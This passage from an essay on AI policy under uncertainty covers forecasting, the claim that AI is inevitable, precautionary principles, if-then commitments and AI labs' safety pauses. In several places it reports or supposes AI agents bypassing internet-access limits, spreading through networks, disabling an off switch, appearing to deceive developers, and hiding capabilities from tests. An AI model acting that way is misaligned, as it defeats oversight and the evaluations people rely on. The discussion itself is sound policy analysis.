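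In *Cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) argues that no choice of such a number is justified when someone is trying to do the most good for everyone, everywhere, at all times. He thinks that to prefer an action on these grounds, people need some reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all its consequences, would prefer it too, and that our understanding of those consequences is too coarse to give us one. He concludes that nobody has impartial grounds for preferring any action to any other, although honesty, compassion and other values can still guide people.

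DiGiovanni rejects the natural objection that unknown benefits and harms should cancel out because nobody knows which way they point. He argues that not knowing the direction does not make the two sides exactly equal, and that each newly discovered consideration gives some information about those still undiscovered. He is right that equality needs an argument. But someone who gives up exact equality can still judge one side somewhat more likely, and he needs a reason to reject every such judgement.

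*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* replies that DiGiovanni confuses a hard question with one that nobody could reasonably judge, however carefully they looked. *The Train to Arbitraryland* adds that it is unclear where understanding becomes too coarse for a best guess. DiGiovanni answers that a comparison fails when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He thinks everyday decisions usually pass this test because people understand the mechanisms or have succeeded in similar situations before.

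That test limits how far DiGiovanni's argument applies to questions like the ones about machine agents. People can study and check whether a security rule will reduce break-ins by AI agents over five years, but not whether it will make the whole future better. DiGiovanni's conclusion is still too strong if it covers every possible pair of actions, but anyone who defends a policy by its effects over millions of years needs to respond to his argument.

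### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Forecasters can also influence the events they predict. In 1948 Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because depositors hear that it will fail and rush to withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Popper called any influence of a prediction on the predicted event the Oedipus effect. In the myth, Oedipus's father abandons him because of a prophecy, and this helps make the prophecy come true.

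A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Fear of this helped produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Counting his warning simply as a bad prediction would be unfair, although some of those countries might never have wanted a bomb.

Moore's law began as a forecast by Gordon Moore in 1965 and helped bring about the progress it predicted. From the early 1990s until 2016, the chip industry published roadmaps that set out what each generation of chips would need. The companies that make lenses, chemicals and factory equipment have to start work years before a chip goes on sale, and each could see from the roadmaps when the others expected to be ready. A manufacturer that believed its rivals would keep to the schedule also had a strong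 reason to keep to it.

The steady trend was therefore partly the result of a plan, but expecting progress did not guarantee it. Around 2000, Intel expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz within about a decade, but heat limited them to just under 4. Moore's law is good evidence that an industry can keep to a demanding schedule when physics allows it, but much weaker evidence that other technologies will improve at the same rate without such coordination.

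Accuracy is an incomplete test of forecasts like these. Suppose investors will fund a project only if a respected forecaster gives it at least a 30% chance of success. Its real chance is 80% with funding and 10% without, so a forecast of either 80% or 10% would be correct. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that when people's reactions vary smoothly with a published forecast, at least one forecast will be accurate after they have reacted to it. There may be several, in which case the forecaster's choice among them helps determine what happens.

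### When "inevitable" is a prediction

The claim that advanced AI is inevitable can have the same effect. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders wrote that it would be difficult to stop people from creating superintelligence because the potential benefits were enormous, costs were falling and the number of developers was growing. They concluded that people had to get it right.

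Calling an outcome inevitable is a prediction if the speaker means that it would happen whatever people realistically chose to do. The speaker should then specify what will happen, by when, and which choices would make no difference. Altman and his colleagues gave the right kind of reasons, since anyone can check whether costs are falling. But these reasons are better evidence that the outcome is hard to stop than that it is inevitable, and costs fall partly because companies such as OpenAI spend money to reduce them.

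A speaker may call an outcome inevitable to justify a decision that is itself one of the outcome's causes. A company might say, "Somebody will build this anyway, so it may as well be us." Suppose five companies are building a machine, and each correctly believes that the other four would finish it without that company's help. No single company could then prevent the machine by withdrawing, but it does not follow that the machine would still be built if all five withdrew. If each would gladly stop provided the others did, they may be continuing mainly because they all believe that nobody else will stop.

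The record of simultaneous invention supports the claim about a single company, because somebody else often makes the same discovery. It provides little evidence about what happens when everyone agrees to hold back. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later nobody has credibly shown that they cloned a person, though many countries ban it and few people have a strong motive to try. AI has far more money behind it, so the comparison shows only that restraint is possible. Nordmann observed, about talk of a race with no "stop-button", that people are less likely to notice they have a choice when it is described as fate.

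### Three ways to plan for contingent futures

People who accept that the future depends on choices can still prepare for it by forecasting what would follow from each choice, writing scenarios, or looking for actions that would work acceptably in many different futures.

Conditional forecasts, such as "If governments ban this kind of agent, the chance of a disaster is 3%", fit Popper's argument well, since they do not require anyone to predict whether the ban will happen. They also let people disagree precisely. But nobody can score the forecast if the condition is never met, and a conditional probability does not necessarily show what the choice would cause.

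Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI incident. Governments would impose a ban with 80% probability after an incident and 10% probability otherwise. The chance of a later disaster is 10% after an incident and 1% otherwise, and a ban halves it either way. An accurate forecaster will then give a 3.5% chance of disaster if there is a ban and 1.5% if there isn't. The ban looks harmful because governments mostly impose it after an incident, when the risk is already higher. If forecasters are also asked to assume an incident, they will give 5% with a ban and 10% without, which shows the ban's benefit, but whoever writes the question has to think of adding that condition.

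Scenarios are better at showing how one event might lead to another and which assumptions a plan depends on. Nordmann has criticised such talk of the future for making one future seem fixed, distracting people from the present and giving an illusion of control. Sergio Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, replies that these criticisms apply to only some uses of the future. People can use a scenario to predict, to plan towards a goal, to explore alternatives, or to examine why a promised future seems plausible or desirable to them. He cites Marianne Boenink, who says that careful scenarios emphasise contingency and do not aim to predict.

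Scenarios are a poor source of probabilities. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has only an 11% chance of happening as written, although each added detail may make it more convincing. Scenarios that include dates and numbers, as *AI 2027* does, at least let others check parts of the story. A single scenario can also become self-fulfilling, which is a good reason to publish several that end differently.

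Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for choosing actions without first agreeing on probabilities. They test each policy against a large number of possible futures, look for the ones in which it fails badly, and revise it. One way to compare the results is by regret, the gap between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best policy would have achieved there. These invented figures show the value of three policies on AI agents:

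| Policy | Agents stay weak | Agents are strong and easy to control | Agents are strong and hard to control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 10 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| Activity logs and an off switch | 8 | 9 | −20 | 20 |
| Ban | 0 | −20 | 0 | 30 |

Logs and an off switch are the best policy only in the sense that they never do far worse than the best alternative, a judgment that doesn't require estimating how likely each future is. But it does depend on which futures are listed. Suppose someone adds a fourth, in which agents learn to disable the switch, and the three policies are worth −100, −90 and 0. The largest regret for logs and a switch rises to 90, and a ban becomes the safest choice. If the new future is extremely unlikely, it is unreasonable to give it this much influence, so people still have to consider probabilities when deciding which futures to list.

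Planners can partly protect themselves against futures they have not listed by choosing policies that are easy to change. For example, a rule that expires after five years unless lawmakers renew it gives them a set date on which to use what they have learned. Waiting five years has a drawback if companies spend that time connecting agents to banks, hospitals and power grids, because the agents may then be very hard to remove even if the rule is easy to change.

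## How much a possibility should count in decisions now

People can agree on how likely a disaster is and still disagree about whether to prepare for it. They may disagree about whether the preparations would work, and they may also differ on whether multiplying probabilities by losses is the right way to decide.

### When preparing pays

Like the $10 billion safety rule, any preparation has a break-even probability. If it costs 1 unit and would halve the chance of a loss of 200, it pays for itself when that chance is above 1%. In general, the threshold is

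*p*\* = *C* / (*f* × *L*),

where *C* is the cost of preparing, *L* is the loss, and *f* is the share of the risk that preparing removes.

Two officials who both put the chance at 2% can therefore reach different decisions if they disagree about how much preparing would reduce the risk. One who accepts these figures will prepare. If the other thinks preparing would remove only a tenth of the risk, his threshold is 1 / (0.1 × 200) = 5%, so he will not.

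The formula treats the choice as now or never, though people can often wait and learn more. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a danger is real, and that a real danger will certainly cause a loss of 200 unless somebody prepares, which halves the risk. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 4. Preparing now costs 1 and leaves an expected loss of 2, for a total of 3. Waiting a year to find out, and preparing only if the danger is real, has an expected cost of 0.02 × (1 + 100) = 2.02. Waiting is the best choice here, but only because late preparations work as well as early ones. If they remove a quarter of the risk instead of half, waiting has an expected cost of 0.02 × (1 + 150) = 3.02 and no advantage over preparing now. Waiting is worse still if an irreversible disaster might happen during the year.

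Precautions can be hard to reverse too. In the early 1980s many countries imposed a lifetime ban on blood donations from men who have sex with men, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson reports in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020) that many countries still had one, which made donors scarcer without making blood safer. Biologists managed a pause better when they postponed some experiments on modified DNA in July 1974, agreed on safeguards the following February, and went back to work.

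The formula also gives strange results when the possible loss is enormous. For a loss of 2 trillion units, the threshold is one in a trillion. Nobody can tell whether a far-fetched story about machine agents has a probability of one in a billion or one in a quadrillion, yet the formula justifies preparing only in the first case.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Hansson questions the usual reason for following expected values, which is that luck evens out over many cases. If compulsory seat belts cut expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, actual deaths will fall by about 100 a year. But suppose someone faces a single choice between a 0.1% chance that 50 people die and a 10% chance that one person dies. The expected numbers of deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, which favours the first option. Luck cannot even out in a single choice, so Hansson sees no compelling reason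 to follow the expected values in this case. He accepts that people can group many rare decisions under one policy, but thinks no group is large enough to even out the effects of a nuclear war.

This weakens one argument for the formula but does not provide a better rule. A government that ignored every risk below one in a million would ignore a thousand companies each running a risk just below that, even though their combined risk would be nearly one in a thousand.

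Hansson's complaint about fairness is easier to accept. A polluting factory may do a country more good than harm, but the people who live next to it bear the health risk and get little of the money. People whose computers an experimental agent might break into are in a similar position.

### Arguments from what might happen

Often nobody has a probability to put into the formula, and people argue from possibilities alone. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2004), an article on nanotechnology, Hansson calls this a mere possibility argument. In the negative version, *A* can lead to *B* and *B* would be bad, so nobody should do *A*. In the positive version, *B* would be good, so somebody should do *A*.

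The mere possibility of harm is sometimes reason enough not to do something. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who puts a newly made pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it might be loaded. He should listen even though there is no reason to think it is loaded, because he gains almost nothing by pulling the trigger. Most decisions about technology are different because the possible benefits also matter. A tiny device that carries drugs to a diseased organ might prove toxic after years of use, but it might also cure people more effectively than present treatments do.

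For almost any possible bad outcome there is a possible good one, and people can invent as many of each as they like. Hansson notes that nearly any action might start a social conflict that ends in war. If people consider only the possibilities somebody has raised, their decision depends on who spoke up.

Hansson therefore proposes a test of alternative effects, which means looking for an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important. For example, an army might attack with insect-sized flying robots, but it might also use them to gather intelligence that makes war less likely. If the two possibilities matter equally, the second only cancels the first. Hansson admits in a note that this doesn't show that anyone should build the robots.

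His test of alternative causes is to ask whether the feared result would be just as plausible without the technology. Critics worried that nanotechnology would widen the gap between those with it and those without. Any useful technology might do that, including one funded in its place, so this is no special reason to stop nanotechnology. Some hopes fail the same test. Nanotechnology might lead to cheap desalination, but biotechnology might too.

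Judging that one possibility is "not less plausible" than another looks like comparing probabilities. Hansson replies that the tests also apply when nobody can tell which of the two is more plausible, so using them doesn't require numbers. That is right, but anyone who can tell which is more plausible is already relying on more than mere possibility.

In *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (2011), Hansson makes these tests part of a longer procedure. It also includes a scientific check of each argument and three signs that a possibility is serious: novelty, a lack of limits in space and time, and interference with complex systems. The last step is to look for a decision that people could defend in retrospect.

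These rough judgements apply the tests to three possibilities about machine agents:

| Possibility | Equally plausible opposite? | As plausible without machine agents? | New? | Limited in space and time? | Interferes with complex systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents widen the gap between rich and poor | Perhaps, since cheap expertise could narrow it | Largely, through other automation | No | No | Yes |
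| A warehouse robot wrecks stock in pursuit of a target | No | Partly, since simpler machines also fail | Slightly | Yes | No |
| Agents spread through many networks without orders to do so | Not really | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The last possibility deserves the most attention. The attack on Hugging Face in July showed that part of it can happen. Agents might also defend networks, but a company can use them for that without giving experimental agents a route to other people's computers, so the benefit does not cancel the danger.

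Novelty is hard to judge because most new things resemble something old. Physicists could answer fears about the Large Hadron Collider by pointing out that particles from space constantly hit the Earth with as much energy or more. The nearest precedent for machine agents is human hackers, but machine agents, unlike hackers, can be copied quickly in large numbers.

Someone applying these signs to the internet in 1990 would have found it new, unlimited and likely to interfere with complex systems. Most people are probably glad that nobody stopped it. The signs are therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than what to forbid.

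Investigating a possible danger can show that it isn't real. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might replace all the natural water on Earth and destroy life. Scientists soon showed that the substance did not exist. If they had stopped their experiments because of the warning, people might still be afraid of it. Investigating machine agents can itself be risky, though, since the July attack happened during a test.

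### Precautionary principles and credible threats

Precautionary principles are rules for acting on dangers that science has not yet established. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two famous versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 goes further, calling for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment and placing the burden of proof on its proponents.

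In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson analysed the form that precautionary principles share. Each has a damage condition (how bad the effect would be), a knowledge condition (how good the evidence for it is) and a remedy. If an activity meets both conditions, people should apply the remedy. Suppose the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough and the remedy is a ban. Machine agents might cause a catastrophe, so the principle requires people to ban them. But the ban might also lead to a catastrophe, for instance if only an agent could have found a cure for some future plague in time, so the principle also forbids the ban. Manson compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the reward might be infinite. That argument works just as well for any other god who might exist.

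In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed limits on when people should use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Without limits, the rule is far too cautious. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, a person following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner would use the rule only when people cannot reliably estimate the probabilities, care little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. The outcomes must also be realistic.

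People disagree about whether machine agents meet the condition about gains. Someone who expects agents to speed up medical research, for example, cares a great deal about what a ban would give up. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) makes the more general objection that several precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong.

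Two cautious rules can also lead to opposite choices. In an example of Hansson's, adding iron acetate might save a lake that may be dying, but the lake might also recover without it or die despite it. The lake's death counts as −12 and the chemical's side effects as −5. The worst possible outcome is −17 with the chemical and −12 without it, so doing nothing is the better choice under maximin. But adding the chemical can turn out at most 5 units worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing can turn out 7 units worse than adding it, so someone who wants to minimise regret will add it.

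Hopster, a philosopher who works on climate uncertainty, reports that all scholars of precaution seem to accept Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic, but defining "realistic" is a puzzle. If it means that a threat's probability is above some level, people need to estimate that probability, which the precautionary principle was meant to let them avoid. If it means only that nobody has ruled the threat out, almost every threat qualifies.

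The bioethicist David Resnik suggests that a threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, assessed by standards such as coherence, precedent and analogy. He adds that a threat can be plausible even if people think it almost impossible. His approach avoids numbers, but it doesn't explain why anyone should spend much on such a threat.

A more useful standard may be to ask how an outcome would come about, and to state which steps have been observed and which are guesses. By this standard, the threat of agents breaking into computers against their developers' wishes is credible, while a permanent takeover by agents is harder to classify.

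### The run-ahead principle

The philosopher Jonathan Birch offers a rule for dealing with the possibility that AI will become sentient, or able to have experiences that feel good or bad. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he starts from a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review, quotes him as explaining that suffering is gratuitous if the activity causing it is indefensible or the precautions fall short of what is proportionate. Under his rule, precautions can be appropriate once the evidence makes a being's sentience a realistic possibility, even if no one has shown that it is sentient.

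Under Birch's run-ahead principle, rules on developing sentient AI should be stricter than present technology warrants because of the risks that could credibly arise as the technology develops. He had already told Undark in 2023 that he did not think ChatGPT was sentient, but was concerned because he did not know what would happen in the next 10 or 20 years (*The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI*).

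Laws take years to write, so lawmakers have good reason to start early. Birch also worries that behaviour is poor evidence of sentience in language models, because they learned from human writing how people describe their feelings. Lawmakers who wait for a convincing sign might therefore never see one, or might be convinced by a machine that feels nothing.

According to *The edge of sentience in AI*, a blog review of Birch's book, Birch considered a moratorium on research but preferred licensing and oversight that develop along with the technology. He thought a moderate moratorium could still allow sentience to arise, while an extreme one would give up the technology's benefits.

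The principle leaves open how far ahead the rules should run. In a 2026 commentary, Zuradzki asks Birch to justify more specifically the priority he gives to avoiding failures to recognise sentience, and to separate kinds of risk aversion that lead to different policies. Both points also apply to machine agents. A regulator could require a laboratory to build isolation strong enough for the agents expected next year. Whether that is prudent or wasteful depends on which forecasts the regulator finds credible.

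### If-then commitments

Another approach ties action to what a model can already do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer commits to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying the model's release or development if those safeguards aren't ready.

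In Karnofsky's main example, the tripwire, or the capability that triggers new requirements, is advising someone well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. A developer whose model can do this may release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If it cannot do both, it should neither release nor keep such a model, so it probably has to pause development when it sees warning signs.

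People who expect the capability next year can accept this commitment, and so can people who think it will never arrive, since they expect the commitment to require little more than testing. Under the run-ahead principle, the two groups would first have to agree on which futures are credible.

But somebody has to find out whether a model has the capability. In the ideal experiment, researchers would give equipment to people without expertise, let only some of them use the model, and see who managed to make a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless organism, or have a human expert play the part of a future model and advise people over Slack, a messaging service. As of 2024, most tests were much simpler sets of questions about subjects such as chemistry and biology.

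A model that does badly on an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may still be unable to guide a person through the real task. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by requiring the safeguards once tests suggest the capability is near.

### Sudden progress and missed capabilities

The buffer has to cover the time needed to build the safeguards. Suppose they take a year to build and the relevant ability doubles every seven months. Then a trigger set at a quarter of the dangerous level gives 14 months' warning, which is enough. If the ability doubles every 3.6 months, as time horizons did in METR's November measurements, the same trigger gives just over seven months' warning, and the safeguards are ready almost five months too late. A sudden jump between one model and the next could make any buffer too small.

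The run-ahead principle works better than an if-then commitment when progress jumps, provided regulators thought a jump was credible and prepared for it. If they did not, their precautions may be too weak or of the wrong kind. The principle works worse when progress stalls, because people keep taking precautions they don't need. As the blood-donation rules show, such precautions may be hard to drop.

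Tests can also miss dangerous capabilities. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have one, and tests detect it in 40 of them with no false alarms. Then 960 models pass, and 10 of them, about 1%, are dangerous. That was the break-even chance in the first example, so a developer who drops every precaution after a pass may be making a mistake. Karnofsky recommends giving experienced testers enough time and resources to get the best performance out of a model. This helps when a model needs better instructions, but it may not be enough if the model is hiding what it can do.

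Precautions taken in advance do not depend on a positive test result, so one missed capability does less damage. But the forecasts used to justify those precautions may rely on the same tests. If testers miss a capability in every model, its trend will look flat, and regulators will see no reason to act early.

The two rules differ less in practice than this comparison suggests. A large buffer makes developers act before a model is dangerous, and Karnofsky wants companies to forecast when they will need each safeguard so they can start work on it. Regulators could require cheap, general protections now, such as isolation and activity logs, and wait to require expensive ones until a capability appears near.

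### What happened to the commitments

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models, including before and during training where appropriate. They also promised to be transparent with the public, except where that would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists details that would help others judge whether the companies were keeping these promises, such as their security measures, who tests the models, and how many weeks the testers have.

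Anthropic acted on its commitment in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against theft and misuse for weapons because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This was the kind of buffer Karnofsky describes.

In 2024 Karnofsky reported that Anthropic had committed to pausing deployment and development whenever it lacked the required safeguards. In February 2026 the company replaced its policy with one built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

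A company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival, which is a serious argument for the change. But in a close race no company has a significant lead, so under the new condition Anthropic doesn't have to pause when pressure to cut corners is probably greatest. The old pledge could at least have shown other companies that somebody was willing to stop.

OpenAI also rewrote its rules in April 2025. The earlier version, which Karnofsky quotes, allowed further development only of models whose risk was rated "high" or below with safeguards in place. OpenAI has since said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

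GPT-6 Astra was a test of the new rules. Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The capability appeared and restrictions followed, so this may be an if-then commitment working as intended, but outsiders can't be sure without knowing how well the restrictions hold.

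In another 2026 pause, OpenAI suspended some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It paused more work in September after an agent in training got around limits on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic paused some riskier training for several weeks that summer, months after it had weakened its pledge. So companies sometimes stop even when rivals are close, but these pauses came after agents had already done something wrong.

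*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, argues that companies should pause because models have already crossed lines that a careful person might have drawn in 2020, such as appearing to deceive people or pretending to share their developers' aims. The post is right to warn that people move these lines as they approach them. But it is easy to choose a line after seeing which ones were crossed, and someone in 2020 might have drawn one at fluent conversation, which would have been a poor reason to stop. A commitment is most useful when people write down in advance why the chosen capability is dangerous.

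Governments can make companies keep their commitments for longer. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But companies set their own thresholds and can change the framework if they publish a justification. In September, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

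### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI changes faster than evidence about its risks arrives. Governments that act too early may commit themselves to measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

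Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), want policy to follow a better scientific understanding of AI risks, especially marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. Hansson's test of alternative causes relies on a similar comparison. While that understanding develops, Bommasani and colleagues want governments to require more transparency, watch for harm, and make if-then commitments by planning which policies they would adopt under which conditions.

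Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence favours some risks over others. Researchers can measure familiar harms more easily than unprecedented ones, and companies control much of the information about their own models. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. Casper and his co-authors propose rules meant mainly to produce evidence, such as registering advanced models, documenting their risks and protecting whistleblowers.

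Both papers want governments to require companies to disclose more. They differ mainly over what governments should do about a serious danger while the evidence is still weak. Casper and his co-authors are right that a lack of evidence means little if nobody had to look for it. But the tobacco comparison is limited, because studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer by the time cigarette companies were asking for more research, while there is still no comparable body of data for some fears about machine agents.

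In the earlier example of waiting, learning whether the danger was real before preparing cut the expected cost from 3 to 2.02. A rule that reliably produced the answer within a year would therefore be worth almost 1 unit, about as much as the preparations cost. It would be worth nothing if the answer came too late to prepare, and little if the company could keep the answer to itself, as Anthropic did with much of the evidence METR saw on how fast AI was speeding up its research.
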